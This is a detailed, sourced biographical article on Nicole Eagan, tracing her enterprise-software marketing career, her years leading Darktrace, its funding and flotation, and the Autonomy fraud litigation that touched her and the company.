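# Nicole Eagan: from enterprise software marketing to Darktrace

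## Her career in software companies before Darktrace

Nicole Eagan is an American technology executive. She was chief executive of Darktrace, a company in Cambridge, England, that sells AI-based cyber defence, and later became its chief strategy and AI officer. Before joining Darktrace, she worked in enterprise software, which companies and public bodies buy, usually under large contracts. All her earlier jobs whose titles are known were in marketing.

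Darktrace's software monitors a customer's computer network from the inside. It builds a statistical picture of how each device and user normally behaves, then flags departures from it, a method the company calls self-learning AI. If a laptop in the accounts department starts copying files at night to a server it has never contacted, the software can raise an alert even if no one has described that attack before. Many older security tools miss new attacks because they compare activity with a list of known ones. Darktrace also sells software that acts on the alerts, known as autonomous response and first sold under the name Antigena. *Leading Autonomous Cyber AI*, the registration document Darktrace published in April 2021 before its flotation, describes Antigena's two modes. It acts against a suspected attack by itself in autonomous mode, and waits for the customer to choose a response in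 human confirmation mode. Darktrace warned investors that this delay could be too long when an attack runs at machine speed.

### Two lists of employers

Eagan's official biographies give few details about her career before Darktrace. The World Economic Forum's *Nicole Eagan*, from her time as chief executive, lists 25 years at Oracle, the American database company, and at "early to late-stage growth companies". The entry in the registration document is nearly the same but lists 30 years. Darktrace's *Nicole Eagan*, on the company's website, adds HP (Hewlett-Packard, the American computer maker), start-ups and venture capital. None of the three gives titles or dates for these jobs, or mentions Autonomy, the Cambridge software company where she was chief marketing officer.

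The stated lengths of her career are not quite consistent either. Twenty-five years up to 2017 or a little later would mean she started in the early 1990s, and 30 years up to 2021 would give roughly the same date. But on the website the 30 years all come before Darktrace, which would mean she started in about 1984. Perhaps someone applied the figure for her whole career to only the part before Darktrace.

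Zonebourse's *Nicole Eagan*, a profile on a French market-data site, has the titles and dates that the biographies lack:

- senior vice-president of global marketing at Peregrine Systems, 2001 to 2004
- vice-president of global marketing at Quest Software, 2004 to 2005
- chief marketing officer and vice-president of marketing at "VerityStream", 2005 to 2006
- chief marketing officer at Autonomy, with no dates

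Zonebourse also lists an undergraduate degree from Montclair State University in New Jersey. Its list and the biographies have no employer in common before Darktrace, but the mismatch is less serious than it looks. An Oracle job could easily predate 2001, when the Zonebourse list begins, and HP bought Autonomy in 2011. The biographies are the only evidence for the Oracle job, but they mention it consistently over several years, and one appears in a document that the UK regulator approved, so there is little reason to doubt that she worked there. Her dates and role at Oracle are unknown.

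### Peregrine, Quest and Verity

Peregrine Systems, of San Diego, sold software that large organisations used to keep track of their computers and run their IT help desks. The dates in the profile cover the company's worst years. Computerwoche's *HP to acquire Peregrine Systems for $425M* reports that Peregrine filed for bankruptcy protection in September 2002, after accounting irregularities that eventually totalled $250 million, and halved its staff the same year. In 2003, Tech Monitor traced the trouble to 16 acquisitions in five years. By then Peregrine had replaced all its top executives. Many prospective customers had put their decisions on hold, and the company was setting up customer councils in North America and Europe to reassure existing customers.

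Anyone in charge of global marketing there between 2001 and 2004 would have spent much of the time on that problem. Neither report names Eagan, though, or connects the marketing department with the accounts. The Peregrine post rests on the Zonebourse profile alone. (HP later agreed to buy Peregrine too, but on the profile's dates Eagan had already left, so this deal cannot be what put HP into her biography.)

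Quest Software, in Aliso Viejo, California, made tools for managing databases and Microsoft systems. Quest Software (2005) said its milestones for 2004 included absorbing Aelita Software, which expanded its Microsoft business, and being named Microsoft's partner of the year. Eagan would have joined that year, though the profile is again the only evidence for her post.

"VerityStream" is harder to identify. Zonebourse describes it as a firm that helps hospitals and clinics check the credentials of their medical staff, which would be an odd stop between Quest and Autonomy. But the same entry gives its start date as April 1988 and its base as Sunnyvale, details that fit a different company, Verity. According to the company-history entry *Verity Inc*, Verity was incorporated in 1988 and had its headquarters in Sunnyvale, California (Zonebourse puts Sunnyvale in Washington state). It sold enterprise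 search (search engines for an organisation's own documents) and had about 11,500 customers.

Verity's sale also fits the profile. In November 2005 Autonomy agreed to pay $507 million in cash for Verity, as Haley (2005) reported in *Autonomy Pays $507M for Verity*, and the two firms expected to close the deal by early 2006. Information Today's *Autonomy and Verity Join Forces in Enterprise Search Market* (2005) described them as competitors. The profile says Eagan left "VerityStream" in 2006 and lists Autonomy as another employer. This seems unlikely to be a coincidence. The most likely explanation is that the data company merged the records of two firms with similar names, and that Eagan worked for Verity.

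That identifies the company in the entry, but the profile is still the only evidence that Eagan worked there. If she did, her short stay included a large product launch. Gilbane's *Verity announces search product family* (2005) describes a set of products, announced that October, that let an employee search a desktop, email, company archives and the public web with a single query. The article does not mention her. At least one Verity executive did go on to Autonomy, since Anthony Bettencourt, Verity's chief executive in 2005, was running an Autonomy division in 2009. The companies' filings and press releases from those years could confirm or correct all three posts.

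### Marketing at Autonomy

The evidence is better for Autonomy, because trade reporters identified Eagan as its chief marketing officer in 2012. Her start date is missing, but if she came over with Verity, she may have spent about six years at Autonomy.

Mike Lynch, a Cambridge-trained engineer, co-founded Autonomy in 1996. Its main product, the Intelligent Data Operating Layer (IDOL), searched material such as emails, phone calls and videos. These lack the labelled fields, like name, date or price, that make an ordinary database easy for a computer to sort. Autonomy estimated that such material made up over 80% of the world's data. IDOL used patterns in it to identify what each item was about, so users could search by idea without guessing a document's exact words or relying on tags added by hand.

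Autonomy sold this engine in many forms, for search, email archiving, legal disclosure and call centres, and it bought other companies to enter new markets. When Autonomy announced that it would buy Interwoven, a maker of website-management software, for $775 million, Smart Data Collective listed Verity among half a dozen earlier purchases and noted that some observers had even called Autonomy a holding company. More than 400 other firms, including HP and Oracle, built Autonomy's technology into their own products.

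A chief marketing officer at an enterprise software company spends less effort on advertising than people might assume. The customers are large organisations, a contract can take months to negotiate, and several people have to agree to it. Marketing has to get the product onto the shortlist and keep it there. This involves finding a name for what the product does that a buyer can repeat to the finance director, persuading existing customers to vouch for it, briefing the analysts whose rankings buyers consult, and running events where sales staff meet potential buyers.

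Autonomy's launch of "Meaning Based Marketing" in 2009 had most of these parts. The company had just acquired Interwoven and needed to give customers a reason to want both firms' products together. It said IDOL would analyze what people wrote about a brand online, sort a website's visitors into groups, and show each visitor the material most likely to persuade them. Autonomy (2009) presented the idea at a roadshow for executives, quoted a supportive manager at Avaya, a telecoms firm that already used products from both companies, and noted that the research firm IDC ranked Autonomy first in enterprise search revenue. When it later announced additions to the range, Autonomy quoted the founder of a club for chief marketing officers. It hoped these officers would buy the products, so whoever held that post at Autonomy was selling to their counterparts at other companies.

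Neither announcement mentions Eagan, and without a starting date it is not certain that she was in the job in 2009. The launch shows what the work involved, but it isn't evidence that she ran the campaign.

*Autonomy Promises to Automate Delivery of Tailored Marketing Messages* (2010), a post on the marketing blog Customer Experience Matrix, discussed Autonomy's paper on the subject. The blogger liked the concept but found little technical detail behind it. The blogger also saw no sign of tailoring on return visits to Autonomy's website, but acknowledged that the software might have correctly identified the visitor as a non-customer.

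### The sale to HP

HP bought Autonomy, then the largest British software company by market value, in 2011. HP's offer became unconditional on 3 October 2011, which bound it to complete the purchase, and the acquisition was complete on 5 January 2012, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Summary of Conclusions* (2022) from the High Court case that HP later brought. CRN's *CEO Lynch Joins Autonomy Executive Exodus From HP* gives the price as $10.3 billion, though some later accounts put it at $11.7 billion.

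Within months, in May 2012, HP reported a sharp fall in Autonomy's licence revenue and removed Lynch. Tech Monitor reported at the time that Eagan, "chief marketing officer", was one of several senior people who had left or were working out their notice, along with the president, Sushovan Hussain, and the chief operating officer, Andrew Kanter. An unnamed source said they were leaving because they could not work with HP. An HP spokesperson told CRN that founders commonly move on after an acquisition. None of the coverage gives Eagan's own reasons.

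The evidence is enough to say that Eagan had resigned from Autonomy by the end of May 2012, though her last working day is uncertain. CRN's report of her departure relied on one anonymous source, HP would not confirm it, and Autonomy's website still listed her as a manager. But Autonomy confirmed to Tech Monitor that everyone on the list had left or resigned. Soon afterwards, CRN noted in *HP Shuffles Autonomy Leadership, Departed Execs Cite Stifling Bureaucracy* that her name was gone from HP's page of Autonomy managers.

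Eagan worked at Autonomy under HP's ownership for roughly eight months of a career of 30 years or more. This is her only documented link to HP, and it very probably explains why her website biography mentions HP. It is a little odd that the biography names the buyer but leaves out Autonomy, where she held the job. Darktrace may have left it out to protect its reputation. HP accused Autonomy in November 2012 of inflating its revenue, fraud cases followed, and Darktrace warned investors in 2021 that its association with Autonomy could damage its reputation. Darktrace also reported that nobody had brought a claim over the sale against the other former Autonomy staff on its management team. However, the biography of Vanessa Colomar, a director, in the same registration document names Autonomy and gives dates, so Darktrace had no general rule against mentioning it.

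### Invoke Capital and the gap before Darktrace

In 2012 Lynch, Hussain and other former Autonomy executives founded Invoke Capital, which invests in European technology companies. Colomar, Autonomy's former head of communications, was a co-founder. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Vanessa Colomar*, a University of Cambridge profile, describes Invoke as forming companies as well as funding them. It credits Invoke with creating Darktrace, to which it gave the first funding, and Luminance, which makes AI for lawyers. Invoke's staff also gave Darktrace management advice under a services contract.

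Eagan may have worked for Invoke. Darktrace disclosed in 2021 that some of its managers and employees who came from Autonomy had also worked for Invoke and invested in it, but it gave no names. Her website biography mentions venture capital, which could refer to Invoke or to other work at any point in her career, and Zonebourse lists no Invoke post for her. Darktrace stated in the registration document that she joined the company in 2014. If that date is right, no source names her employer for the roughly two years between Autonomy and Darktrace.

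## Founding Darktrace and serving as chief executive, 2013 to 2020

Darktrace's *Registration Document* fills at least part of that two-year gap. Its passage on Invoke's services lists four executives who had worked for Autonomy and then for Invoke before moving onto Darktrace's payroll in November 2014: Eagan, Poppy Gustafsson, Jack Stockdale and Emily Orton. It doesn't say when Eagan started at Invoke, so some of the two years may still be unaccounted for. Her time there bears directly on whether she co-founded Darktrace, which the sources disagree about.

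### Who founded Darktrace

Lynch's own account, in IBTimes UK's *Creating Darktrace*, doesn't mention Eagan. He traced the idea for the company to his time on the BBC's board, when some staff were looking up celebrities' salaries and leaking them to the press. Security software at the time tried to keep intruders out, which didn't help against people already inside. Lynch's approach to this problem became Darktrace's self-learning AI. He compared it to the human immune system, and Darktrace called its first product the Enterprise Immune System. Invoke's incubator, DVL, assembled a team that included Stockdale on the technology and Gustafsson, an accountant. Invoke spun the company off in spring 2013. Invoke's staff then ran Darktrace's daily operations while the developers worked on the product, and people kept moving from Invoke to Darktrace as it grew.

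In September 2013, Darktrace's first public announcement, *Invoke Capital makes first investment in fundamental cyber security technology* (2013), featured people other than Eagan. It introduced Steve Huxter as managing director and credited the founders with a combined seventy years in cyber operations. It attributed the technology to University of Cambridge research on recursive Bayesian estimation, a way of revising an estimate each time new data arrives. The software slightly adjusts its estimate of a laptop's normal behavior with every connection the laptop makes.

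Dave Palmer best fits that description of the founders. He had worked in government intelligence for more than ten years, at GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency) and MI5 (its domestic security service), where he replaced and secured entire global networks and managed recovery from critical incidents. Darktrace's *Executive Team*, a web page from about 2017 or early 2018, lists several others with similar backgrounds. Michael Beck had defended British government systems and deployed with military commands as a civilian adviser, and Nick Trim had worked on human intelligence and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). The Cambridge mathematicians are harder to identify. Stockdale, who oversaw the Bayesian models, has a computer science degree from Lancaster, and Palmer has one from Birmingham.

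Sources differ on whether Eagan co-founded Darktrace. *Darktrace IPO* (2021), an article from the English accountancy body ICAEW, states that Gustafsson founded the company in 2013 with Palmer, Orton, Stockdale and Eagan. Hackett (2017), in *Cybersecurity Startup Darktrace Worth $825 Million After New Funding*, called her "cofounder and CEO", and a Constellation Research biography written after she became strategy chief also calls her a co-founder. But biographies from her years as chief executive mostly don't call her a co-founder. The *Executive Team* page gives that title to Gustafsson but not to Eagan, and Worth magazine's profile says she has led the company "since 2014". According to the registration document, Palmer and Stockdale joined "at founding" and Eagan joined in 2014.

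Eagan's job at Invoke could partly reconcile the two accounts. The date she joined Darktrace's payroll can't settle which is right, because Stockdale joined it in the same month and is still counted as present at the founding. Eagan was chief executive for about two months before she became an employee, so people did work for Darktrace while Invoke employed them. She may have been doing so in 2013.

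But this applies equally to Stockdale. He and Eagan both moved from Autonomy to Invoke to Darktrace, yet the company's biographies, in a document for which its directors took legal responsibility, say that he joined "at founding" and she joined later. The best reading is that she came to Darktrace in 2014 to run it, and that any part she had in 2013 was as a member of Invoke's staff, though no source describes such work.

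People have used the title "co-founder" loosely. IBTimes UK's *GCHQ's Andrew France to Head Mike Lynch-Backed Cyber Security Firm Darktrace* calls Huxter a co-founder. Istari's *Andy France* calls France one too, though he did not leave GCHQ until the end of 2013. Adding these two to ICAEW's list makes seven co-founders.

### Invoke's money and the first chief executives

Invoke's initial funding came in two parts. In June 2013 it paid £10,000 for shares in Darktrace Holdings, then the group's parent company, and between 2013 and 2015 it lent a further £6.6 million, unsecured and free of interest. IBTimes UK reported at the time that Invoke had invested between $10 million and $20 million in 2013. The loans come to about $11 million at the exchange rate of early 2014, so the bottom of that range is about right for the whole three years and too high for 2013 alone. Darktrace later repaid the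 loans in full out of money from other investors. Invoke kept its shares, and according to Business Insider it still held 41% of the company in 2019. (Where Invoke's money came from later became a legal risk for Darktrace.)

Eagan was at least the third person to run the company. Huxter was managing director until January 2014, when Darktrace announced France as chief executive and Huxter became chief operating officer. *GCHQ Defence chief to head cyber security start-up Darktrace* (Williams-Grut, 2014) reported that France had spent thirty years at GCHQ and had been responsible for protecting government data and critical infrastructure from cyber attack.

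France was chief executive only briefly. The Wall Street Journal interviewed him in that role in July 2014, according to Smellie (2014), in *Wynyard hires former Darktrace, GCHQ officer Andrew France*. Eagan joined the board of Darktrace Holdings as chief executive in September. By November, France had spent some time on Darktrace's advisory board and become "strategic adviser for intelligence" at a New Zealand security software firm, a post that appears to have been part-time. None of the reports explains the change, but it fits the company's stage. A former GCHQ official could vouch for an unfamiliar product, but Darktrace now had to sell it in many countries and raise money from outside investors. The first outside round closed five months after Eagan's appointment.

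### Sole and joint chief executive

According to the board history in the registration document, Gustafsson became co-chief executive in October 2016. Eagan kept her title as chief executive and her board seat until May 2020, when she gave up both and Gustafsson joined the board as chief executive. This overlap explains why Gustafsson's biography in the same document lists her as chief executive of the group "since 2016", while Eagan's own biographies call her chief executive, without qualification, well after that date.

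Eagan was sole chief executive for about two years, from September 2014 to October 2016, and then joint chief executive with Gustafsson for about three and a half years. Describing Gustafsson as chief executive "since 2016" is correct as long as the reader knows that she shared the job with Eagan until 2020.

Other sources support these dates. ICAEW reports that Gustafsson moved from chief financial officer to chief operating officer in April 2016 and became chief executive six months later, in October. In 2019, Business Insider called Gustafsson co-chief executive and Eagan the "other CEO".

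Eagan and Gustafsson may not have been equal partners at first. The *Executive Team* page lists Eagan as "Chief Executive Officer" and Gustafsson as "Chief Executive Officer, EMEA", in charge of Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Of the two, only Eagan was on the board, where the other directors in the document's history were investors' nominees or outsiders. In April 2021 she held 56,590 shares, including options, more than Gustafsson, Stockdale and Orton combined. The disclosure does not explain why her holding was so much larger, but it would make sense for someone hired to run the company early on.

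### Selling the product

In interviews from these years, Eagan talked mostly about Darktrace's growth and where it was coming from. When the American private equity firm KKR led an investment in July 2016, she said Darktrace had chosen the firm because its global network would support expansion abroad (Hackett, 2016, *This Cybersecurity Startup Raised $65 Million to Track Digital Intruders*). A year later she told Hackett that Darktrace would spend most of the next round on sales and marketing staff in the Americas and Asia. Darktrace's American sales had tripled in the previous year and its headcount had doubled to 500. In UKTN's *Cambridge-based Darktrace gets $75m Series D at $825m valuation* (2017), she also pointed to rapid expansion in Latin America and Asia Pacific.

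Darktrace described its sales method to investors in 2021. A salesperson offered a trial, and the prospective customer connected Darktrace's sensors to its network, which took about an hour on average. The software then reported what looked wrong. In 2020 about 74% of trials found serious vulnerabilities, by Darktrace's count. Prospective customers could therefore see problems in their own networks before deciding whether to buy, which must have been much more persuasive than a presentation. New salespeople began delivering trials in their third month and closing sales in their fifth. Growth depended largely on how many salespeople the company had, which explains why Eagan planned to spend new money on hiring more.

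Many of the people running these sales came from Autonomy, Eagan's old employer. The heads of North America, Asia Pacific, Italy, and France and Spain on the *Executive Team* page had all worked there. Rob Sass, the head of North America, had joined Autonomy through Verity, as Eagan probably did.

According to Hackett, Darktrace introduced Antigena, its autonomous response product, early in 2017, shortly before the malicious programs WannaCry and NotPetya spread through business networks around the world. Antigena was meant to stop fast-moving attacks. "Orders started coming in quite rapidly when those attacks happened," Eagan said. The size of the effect is unclear. Darktrace announced in 2018 that Antigena deployments had risen 30% in a quarter, but it didn't say how many customers used the product.

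The customer counts reported for this period seem inconsistent. Hackett reported more than 1,000 customers in July 2016 and 1,000 again in July 2017, although the value of Darktrace's contracts had grown by 140% in between. Darktrace later put its customer count for June 2018 at 1,659. The 2016 figure may have been the number of installations, since one customer can have several. Darktrace (2017) advertised 2,000 deployments in January 2017.

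### How much the rounds raised

Eagan's biographies credit her with two rounds of investment. Cyber Security Summit has her helping to secure $65 million in the Series C (the third main round), and the *Executive Team* page has $75 million in the Series D. The registration document gives about $34 million and $50 million. SecurityWeek listed the figures announced for all five rounds, which makes a comparison possible:

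| Round | Announced | Registration document |
|---|---|---|
| Series A, early 2015 | $18m | about $10m |
| Series B, July 2015 | $22.5m | about $39m |
| Series C, July 2016 | $65m | about $34m |
| Series D, July 2017 | $75m | about $50m |
| Series E, September 2018 | $50m | about $50m |

The difference for the two rounds in her biographies is $56 million. One possible explanation is that investors bought some of their shares from existing shareholders. If a fund spends $50 million on new shares and $25 million on shares from an early backer, it can truthfully announce a $75 million investment, but the company receives only $50 million.

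The registration document fits this, because it calls the rounds "primary share issues", meaning sales of new shares by the company itself. The accounts fit too. Simpson Thacher's *KKR Participates in Darktrace's Latest Investment Round* (2017), a notice from KKR's lawyers, reported that the Series D was expected to close by the end of July 2017. In the financial year that began that month, Darktrace received $49.75 million from issuing shares. The following year's $50.1 million almost exactly matches the Series E, so the other $25 million did not arrive late.

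The Series C can be checked in a similar way against share premium, the account that receives nearly all the money investors pay for new shares. On 1 July 2017 it stood at $81.8 million, close to the $83 million total of the document's figures for the first three rounds. If the Series C had raised $65 million of new money, the total would have been about $114 million, and exchange rates and fees could hardly explain a difference that large.

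The lawyers' notice is evidence against this. It describes the Series D as "$75 million of new equity", which is hard to reconcile with the accounts. But the lawyers wrote it before the deal closed, and may have meant only that investors were putting in fresh money.

So Darktrace received about $84 million from the two rounds, not $140 million. The most likely explanation for the other $56 million is that existing shareholders sold shares, as they did at other times. Bloomberg's *Darktrace Said to Hit $1.25 Billion Valuation in Stock Sale* (2018) reported that two early investors had sold shares to the private equity firm Vitruvian that April. In July 2020, after Eagan had stepped down as chief executive, Darktrace borrowed $163 million through notes convertible into shares and used $127 million of it to buy part of Invoke's holding. Lynch told Global Venturing that there was no room for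 Invoke in the 2016 Series C because KKR had a minimum size for its investments. If KKR wanted a larger stake than Darktrace wished to issue, it would have had a reason to buy existing shares as well. Still, no source names a seller in 2016 or 2017, and the explanation doesn't work for the Series B, where the announced figure is the lower of the two.

### Contract value and revenue

The *Executive Team* page also credits Eagan with leading Darktrace to "$300 million in contract value". Contract value is different from annual revenue, which was $79.4 million in the year to June 2018.

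Contract value counts everything a customer has agreed to pay over the life of a contract. A customer that signs for three years at $1 million a year adds $3 million to contract value on signing, but $1 million to revenue in each of the three years. Darktrace's figure also seems to have been a running total of everything it had ever sold. It announced $200 million in July 2017 and over $400 million a year later, an increase about equal to the $209 million in new bookings that Business Insider reported for the year in between. Such a total can fall only if the company removes cancelled contracts, so it is a poor measure of how much business Darktrace was doing in any one year.

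The accounts are a better guide:

| Year to 30 June | Revenue | Sales and marketing | Operating loss | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $79.4m | $91.1m | $40.6m | 1,659 |
| 2019 | $137.0m | $130.5m | $36.2m | 2,731 |
| 2020 | $199.1m | $163.1m | $24.9m | 3,858 |

Revenue was £31 million, or about $41 million, in the year to June 2017, and had grown almost fivefold by the time Eagan stepped down as chief executive. In 2018 Darktrace spent $1.15 on sales and marketing for every dollar of revenue, and about 9 cents on research and development. By 2020 it spent 82 cents and 6 cents respectively. Investors evidently thought the spending worthwhile, since they valued the company at just over $400 million in July 2016 and $1.65 billion in September 2018. Eagan said that year that Darktrace had not been looking for new capital, according to SecurityWeek.

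It is hard to say how much of this growth to credit to Eagan. The table covers only years when she shared the chief executive job with Gustafsson. For the two years when she ran the company alone, the main growth figure is Darktrace's claim in July 2016 that revenue had risen 600% in a year, but the company did not publish the underlying revenue figures.

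## Strategy and AI officer, the flotation and the Autonomy connection

After stepping down as chief executive in May 2020, Eagan stayed at Darktrace as chief strategy officer, and by April 2021 she was also AI officer. Companies House's *Darktrace Holdings Limited*, the company's entry in the UK register, records that she left the board on 11 May. Darktrace gave investors no reason for the change. The company floated a year later, and a single chief executive may have been easier to present to the stock market than two, but no source confirms this.

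### A narrower job

According to Darktrace's registration document, Eagan's duties were to shape the group's strategic plan, give direction on products, and lead its "AI vision" with Stockdale, the chief technology officer.

By 2024 her biography described the job differently, in a version still on the website of Constellation Research, an American research firm. It called her role advisory, with responsibility for formulating and documenting strategy. She was to make sure that strategic projects fitted the chief technology officer's product direction and the chief revenue officer's sales goals.

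In 2021 Eagan gave product direction herself, and by 2024 that was Stockdale's job. This looks like a loss of authority, though people often write such biographies loosely. "Advisory" can't have meant that she was outside management, because Darktrace filed disclosures of her dealings in its shares until October 2024. UK market rules require these disclosures for a listed company's senior managers, and cover executives below board level only if they regularly see inside information and can take decisions that affect the company's future.

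The later biography also says she was involved in governing the "responsible, ethical use of AI" in Darktrace's products and in compliance with its policies. At Darktrace, such work might include deciding when autonomous response may act without a person's approval, or which customer data the software may learn from. But the biography names no policy, committee or decision, and there is no other evidence of what she did. Its wording suggests she took part in this work but did not necessarily lead it.

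### The flotation and her shares

Darktrace plc priced its shares at 250 pence on 30 April 2021, which valued the company at about £1.7 billion, and listed them in London on 6 May, according to LexisNexis' *Deal Name (IPOs): Darktrace plc*. Darktrace said in its annual report that the sale raised £171 million before costs.

Eagan was not on the new company's board. Gustafsson and Catherine Graham, the chief financial officer, were the only executives among its nine directors. The registration document named Eagan, Palmer and Stockdale as the three senior managers below the board whose experience mattered most to the business.

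Her 56,590 shares in April 2021 were 2.36% of the company, counting options. There were about 2.4 million shares in April, but a value of £1.7 billion at 250 pence each implies about 680 million, so Darktrace must have divided its shares into many more before the flotation. Later filings give her holding in the new shares.

Eagan did not take part when employees sold shares together in April 2022. Darktrace said that Gustafsson and Stockdale were the only senior managers selling. Her first known sale came that August. According to Darktrace's *Director/PDMR Shareholding* (2022), it was less than 1.8% of her total holding, including shares she had not yet earned outright. That implies a total of at least 13.9 million shares, worth about £56 million at that day's price.

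| Date of sale | Shares | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2022 | 250,538 | £1.0m |
| 18 to 22 November 2022 | 1,307,394 | £5.0m |
| July 2023 | 585,425 | £2.3m |
| 15 and 19 March 2024 | 816,657 | £3.9m |

Darktrace (2022) disclosed that the November sales took place on three days under a single dealing instruction, and Alliance News' *DIRECTOR DEALINGS* gave the total. The last two rows come from Darktrace's *Director/PDMR Shareholding* and Darktrace (2024), with proceeds calculated from the prices in those filings. Altogether, Eagan sold about 3 million shares for roughly £12 million. That is around a fifth of her August 2022 holding, so unless she made other sales, she still had most of her stake when the company was acquired in 2024.

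### The Autonomy cases

HP's accusation that Autonomy had inflated its figures led to criminal cases in the United States and a civil case in London, with very different results.

American authorities first charged Hussain, Autonomy's former finance chief, in November 2016, the month he left Darktrace's board. A jury convicted him in April 2018, and he received a five-year prison sentence. An appeal court upheld the verdict in 2020. Prosecutors charged Lynch in November 2018, along with Stephen Chamberlain, a former Autonomy finance executive who had worked at Darktrace since 2016. Lynch left Darktrace's board that month. A San Francisco jury acquitted both men in June 2024, and Lynch died that August.

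In London, HP sued Lynch and Hussain for about $5 billion. The trial ended in January 2020. *Summary of Conclusions of Mr Justice Hildyard* (Hildyard, 2022) gave the main findings in January 2022, and the full judgment followed on 17 May. Hildyard ruled that HP's claims had "substantially succeeded". He found that Autonomy's central management had used accounting "levers" to make the business look healthier than it was. One was to record a sale to a reseller before any final customer had agreed to buy. If no customer appeared, Autonomy could rescue the reseller by buying something from it in return.

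Hildyard later put HP's losses at nearly £698 million, far below its claim. His judgment of 24 March 2026 dealt with the remaining questions (Hildyard, 2026), and Law Gazette reported that he ordered Lynch's estate to pay $236 million in interest. RTÉ reported that the court refused the estate permission to appeal, but the estate could still apply directly to the Court of Appeal.

An American jury cleared Lynch of fraud after an English civil judge had found him liable for it. The jury needed proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt to convict, while the judge had to decide only which account was more probable. The acquittal therefore doesn't overturn the civil findings, though these don't amount to a criminal conviction.

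### What the High Court said about Eagan

In his 2022 judgment, Hildyard discussed Eagan and two other former Autonomy executives who might have testified at the trial but did not. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted his conclusion that all three were "part of a clique" that shared responsibility with Lynch and Hussain for operating the levers.

The judge's finding goes well beyond her past employment at Autonomy, and it deserves weight because he had heard a long trial. However, HP brought no claim against Eagan, and she had no lawyers in court. The finding shows how the judge understood Autonomy's management, but it does not make her liable for anything. The press reports leave out what he thought she had done and do not link her to any particular transaction. The levers were accounting methods, whereas she worked in marketing.

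Darktrace's shares fell 12% to 335 pence on the news the next morning, according to Sharecast News' *Darktrace executive named in Autonomy ruling*. Neither the company nor Eagan had commented by then. Darktrace responded a day later, according to White and Townsend's *Darktrace distances itself from HP Autonomy legal row*. It said none of its acting executives had been a party to the case or was the target of any investigation, and that it saw no link between itself and HP's action against Lynch. The statement described Eagan's legal position but did not address the finding itself.

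A year before the judgment, Darktrace had warned investors in its registration document that the judge might criticise the evidence of current directors or employees, and that this could hurt its share price. The judgment did hurt the share price, although the executive in question had not testified.

### The risk to Darktrace

Darktrace's own legal risk came mainly from its first funding. HP paid Lynch and Hussain for their Autonomy shares in 2011. If that money was the proceeds of fraud and they put some of it into Invoke, it might have reached Darktrace through Invoke's early investment and loans. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a company can commit a money-laundering offence by handling such money if it knows or suspects that the money came from crime.

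Darktrace's directors rated the risk of a successful prosecution as low in both Britain and the United States. They also believed that the shares on sale in the flotation could not count as criminal property, a concern for potential buyers. The closure of the Serious Fraud Office's investigation into the Autonomy sale in 2015 supported their view. The British agency closed it partly for lack of evidence and partly because it left the rest to the Americans. But the directors were judging their own company just before a share sale, and the case they were most uncertain about had not yet come to trial. Lynch's acquittal three years later made a prosecution of Darktrace even less likely, though Hussain's conviction stands.

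In 2018 the US Department of Justice sent Darktrace Holdings subpoenas (legal demands for information) about HP, Autonomy, Invoke, and Darktrace's hiring of former Autonomy employees and the shares it had issued to them. Prosecutors alleged that Lynch had used Invoke and related companies to pay former Autonomy staff, and had caused one of these companies to hire Chamberlain. Darktrace believed it was that company. It complied with the subpoenas, heard nothing more, and said in 2021 that to its knowledge it was not a target. Prosecutors often send subpoenas to companies they don't suspect. Darktrace did not name any of the employees the subpoenas covered.

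Critics of the flotation were more concerned about Lynch's continuing influence. Verdict, a technology news site, pointed to dozens of former Autonomy executives on Darktrace's payroll and said the Swiss bank UBS had reportedly withdrawn from the offering over concerns about Lynch. Gustafsson replied that Lynch was an early investor and was not involved in running the company day to day. But Lynch still advised Darktrace on science and technology, and Vanessa Colomar of Invoke sat on the new board.

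Lynch, Hussain and their families also owned a large part of Darktrace. The company put their combined stake at 18.55%, but this seems too low, because its own list of shareholders shows Lynch and his wife, Angela Bacares, holding exactly that much between them. Adding Hussain's 2.81% would bring the total to about 21.4%.

Darktrace was cutting its ties with Invoke before the flotation. It ended Invoke's services contract, at a cost of £1.2 million, and separated their offices. Invoke's shareholders agreed not to interfere in daily operations. GlobalCapital's *Governance concerns won't derail Darktrace's IPO* correctly predicted that governance concerns would not stop the sale.

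### The short seller's report

In January 2023, Quintessential Capital Management, an American investment firm that had bet on a fall in Darktrace's share price, attacked the company more directly. It argued that Darktrace might have overstated its sales and growth, partly through dealings with resellers. If a reseller buys software that no customer is going to use, the software company's revenue rises without any real demand. The accusation recalled the Autonomy case. Resellers and other partners were involved in about 35% of Darktrace's revenue, according to the registration document.

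Darktrace rejected the claims and hired the accounting firm EY to review its financial processes and controls. EY found no material errors, meaning none large enough to change an investor's view of the accounts. Both firms had a financial interest, since Quintessential stood to profit if the shares fell and Darktrace was paying EY. But EY could examine the company's internal contracts and records, which Quintessential could not, so its finding is the better evidence on whether the accounts were sound. EY's finding is not evidence about what happened at Autonomy more than a decade earlier.

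### The sale to Thoma Bravo

Thoma Bravo, an American private equity firm, agreed in April 2024 to buy Darktrace. UKTN's *Darktrace CEO steps down amid private equity takeover* (2024) gives the value as £4.2 billion, about two and a half times the company's value at flotation. The purchase used a scheme of arrangement, which binds every shareholder once a large enough majority and a court have approved it. The court approved the scheme on 24 September. It took effect on 1 October, and Darktrace left the stock market, as Darktrace (2024) announced.

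The takeover also gave senior managers their share awards early. Eagan received 206,367 shares, mostly from performance awards, according to Darktrace's *Director/PDMR Shareholding* (2024). They were worth about $1.6 million at the offer price of $7.75 a share, a small addition to what she already owned. The filing still listed her as chief strategy officer and AI officer.

Gustafsson had already stepped down with immediate effect in September 2024, and Darktrace's *Directorate Change* named Jill Popelka, the chief operating officer, as her successor. Popelka left the board of Darktrace Holdings in January 2026. Ed Jennings succeeded an interim chief executive that March, as Darktrace (2026) announced.

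### Strategic adviser

Eagan kept her old title for some months under the new owner. It was still on Darktrace's web page *Our executive leadership team* in March 2025. By September, Darktrace had changed it to "Co-founder and Strategic Advisor", and Phil Pearson was chief strategy officer. Like Eagan, Pearson had an Invoke background, having been one of the firm's nominees on the board of Darktrace Holdings from 2018 to 2021. Palmer and Orton were no longer on the page, but Stockdale still was.

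With the new title, Darktrace counted her as a founder, which it had not done in the registration document.

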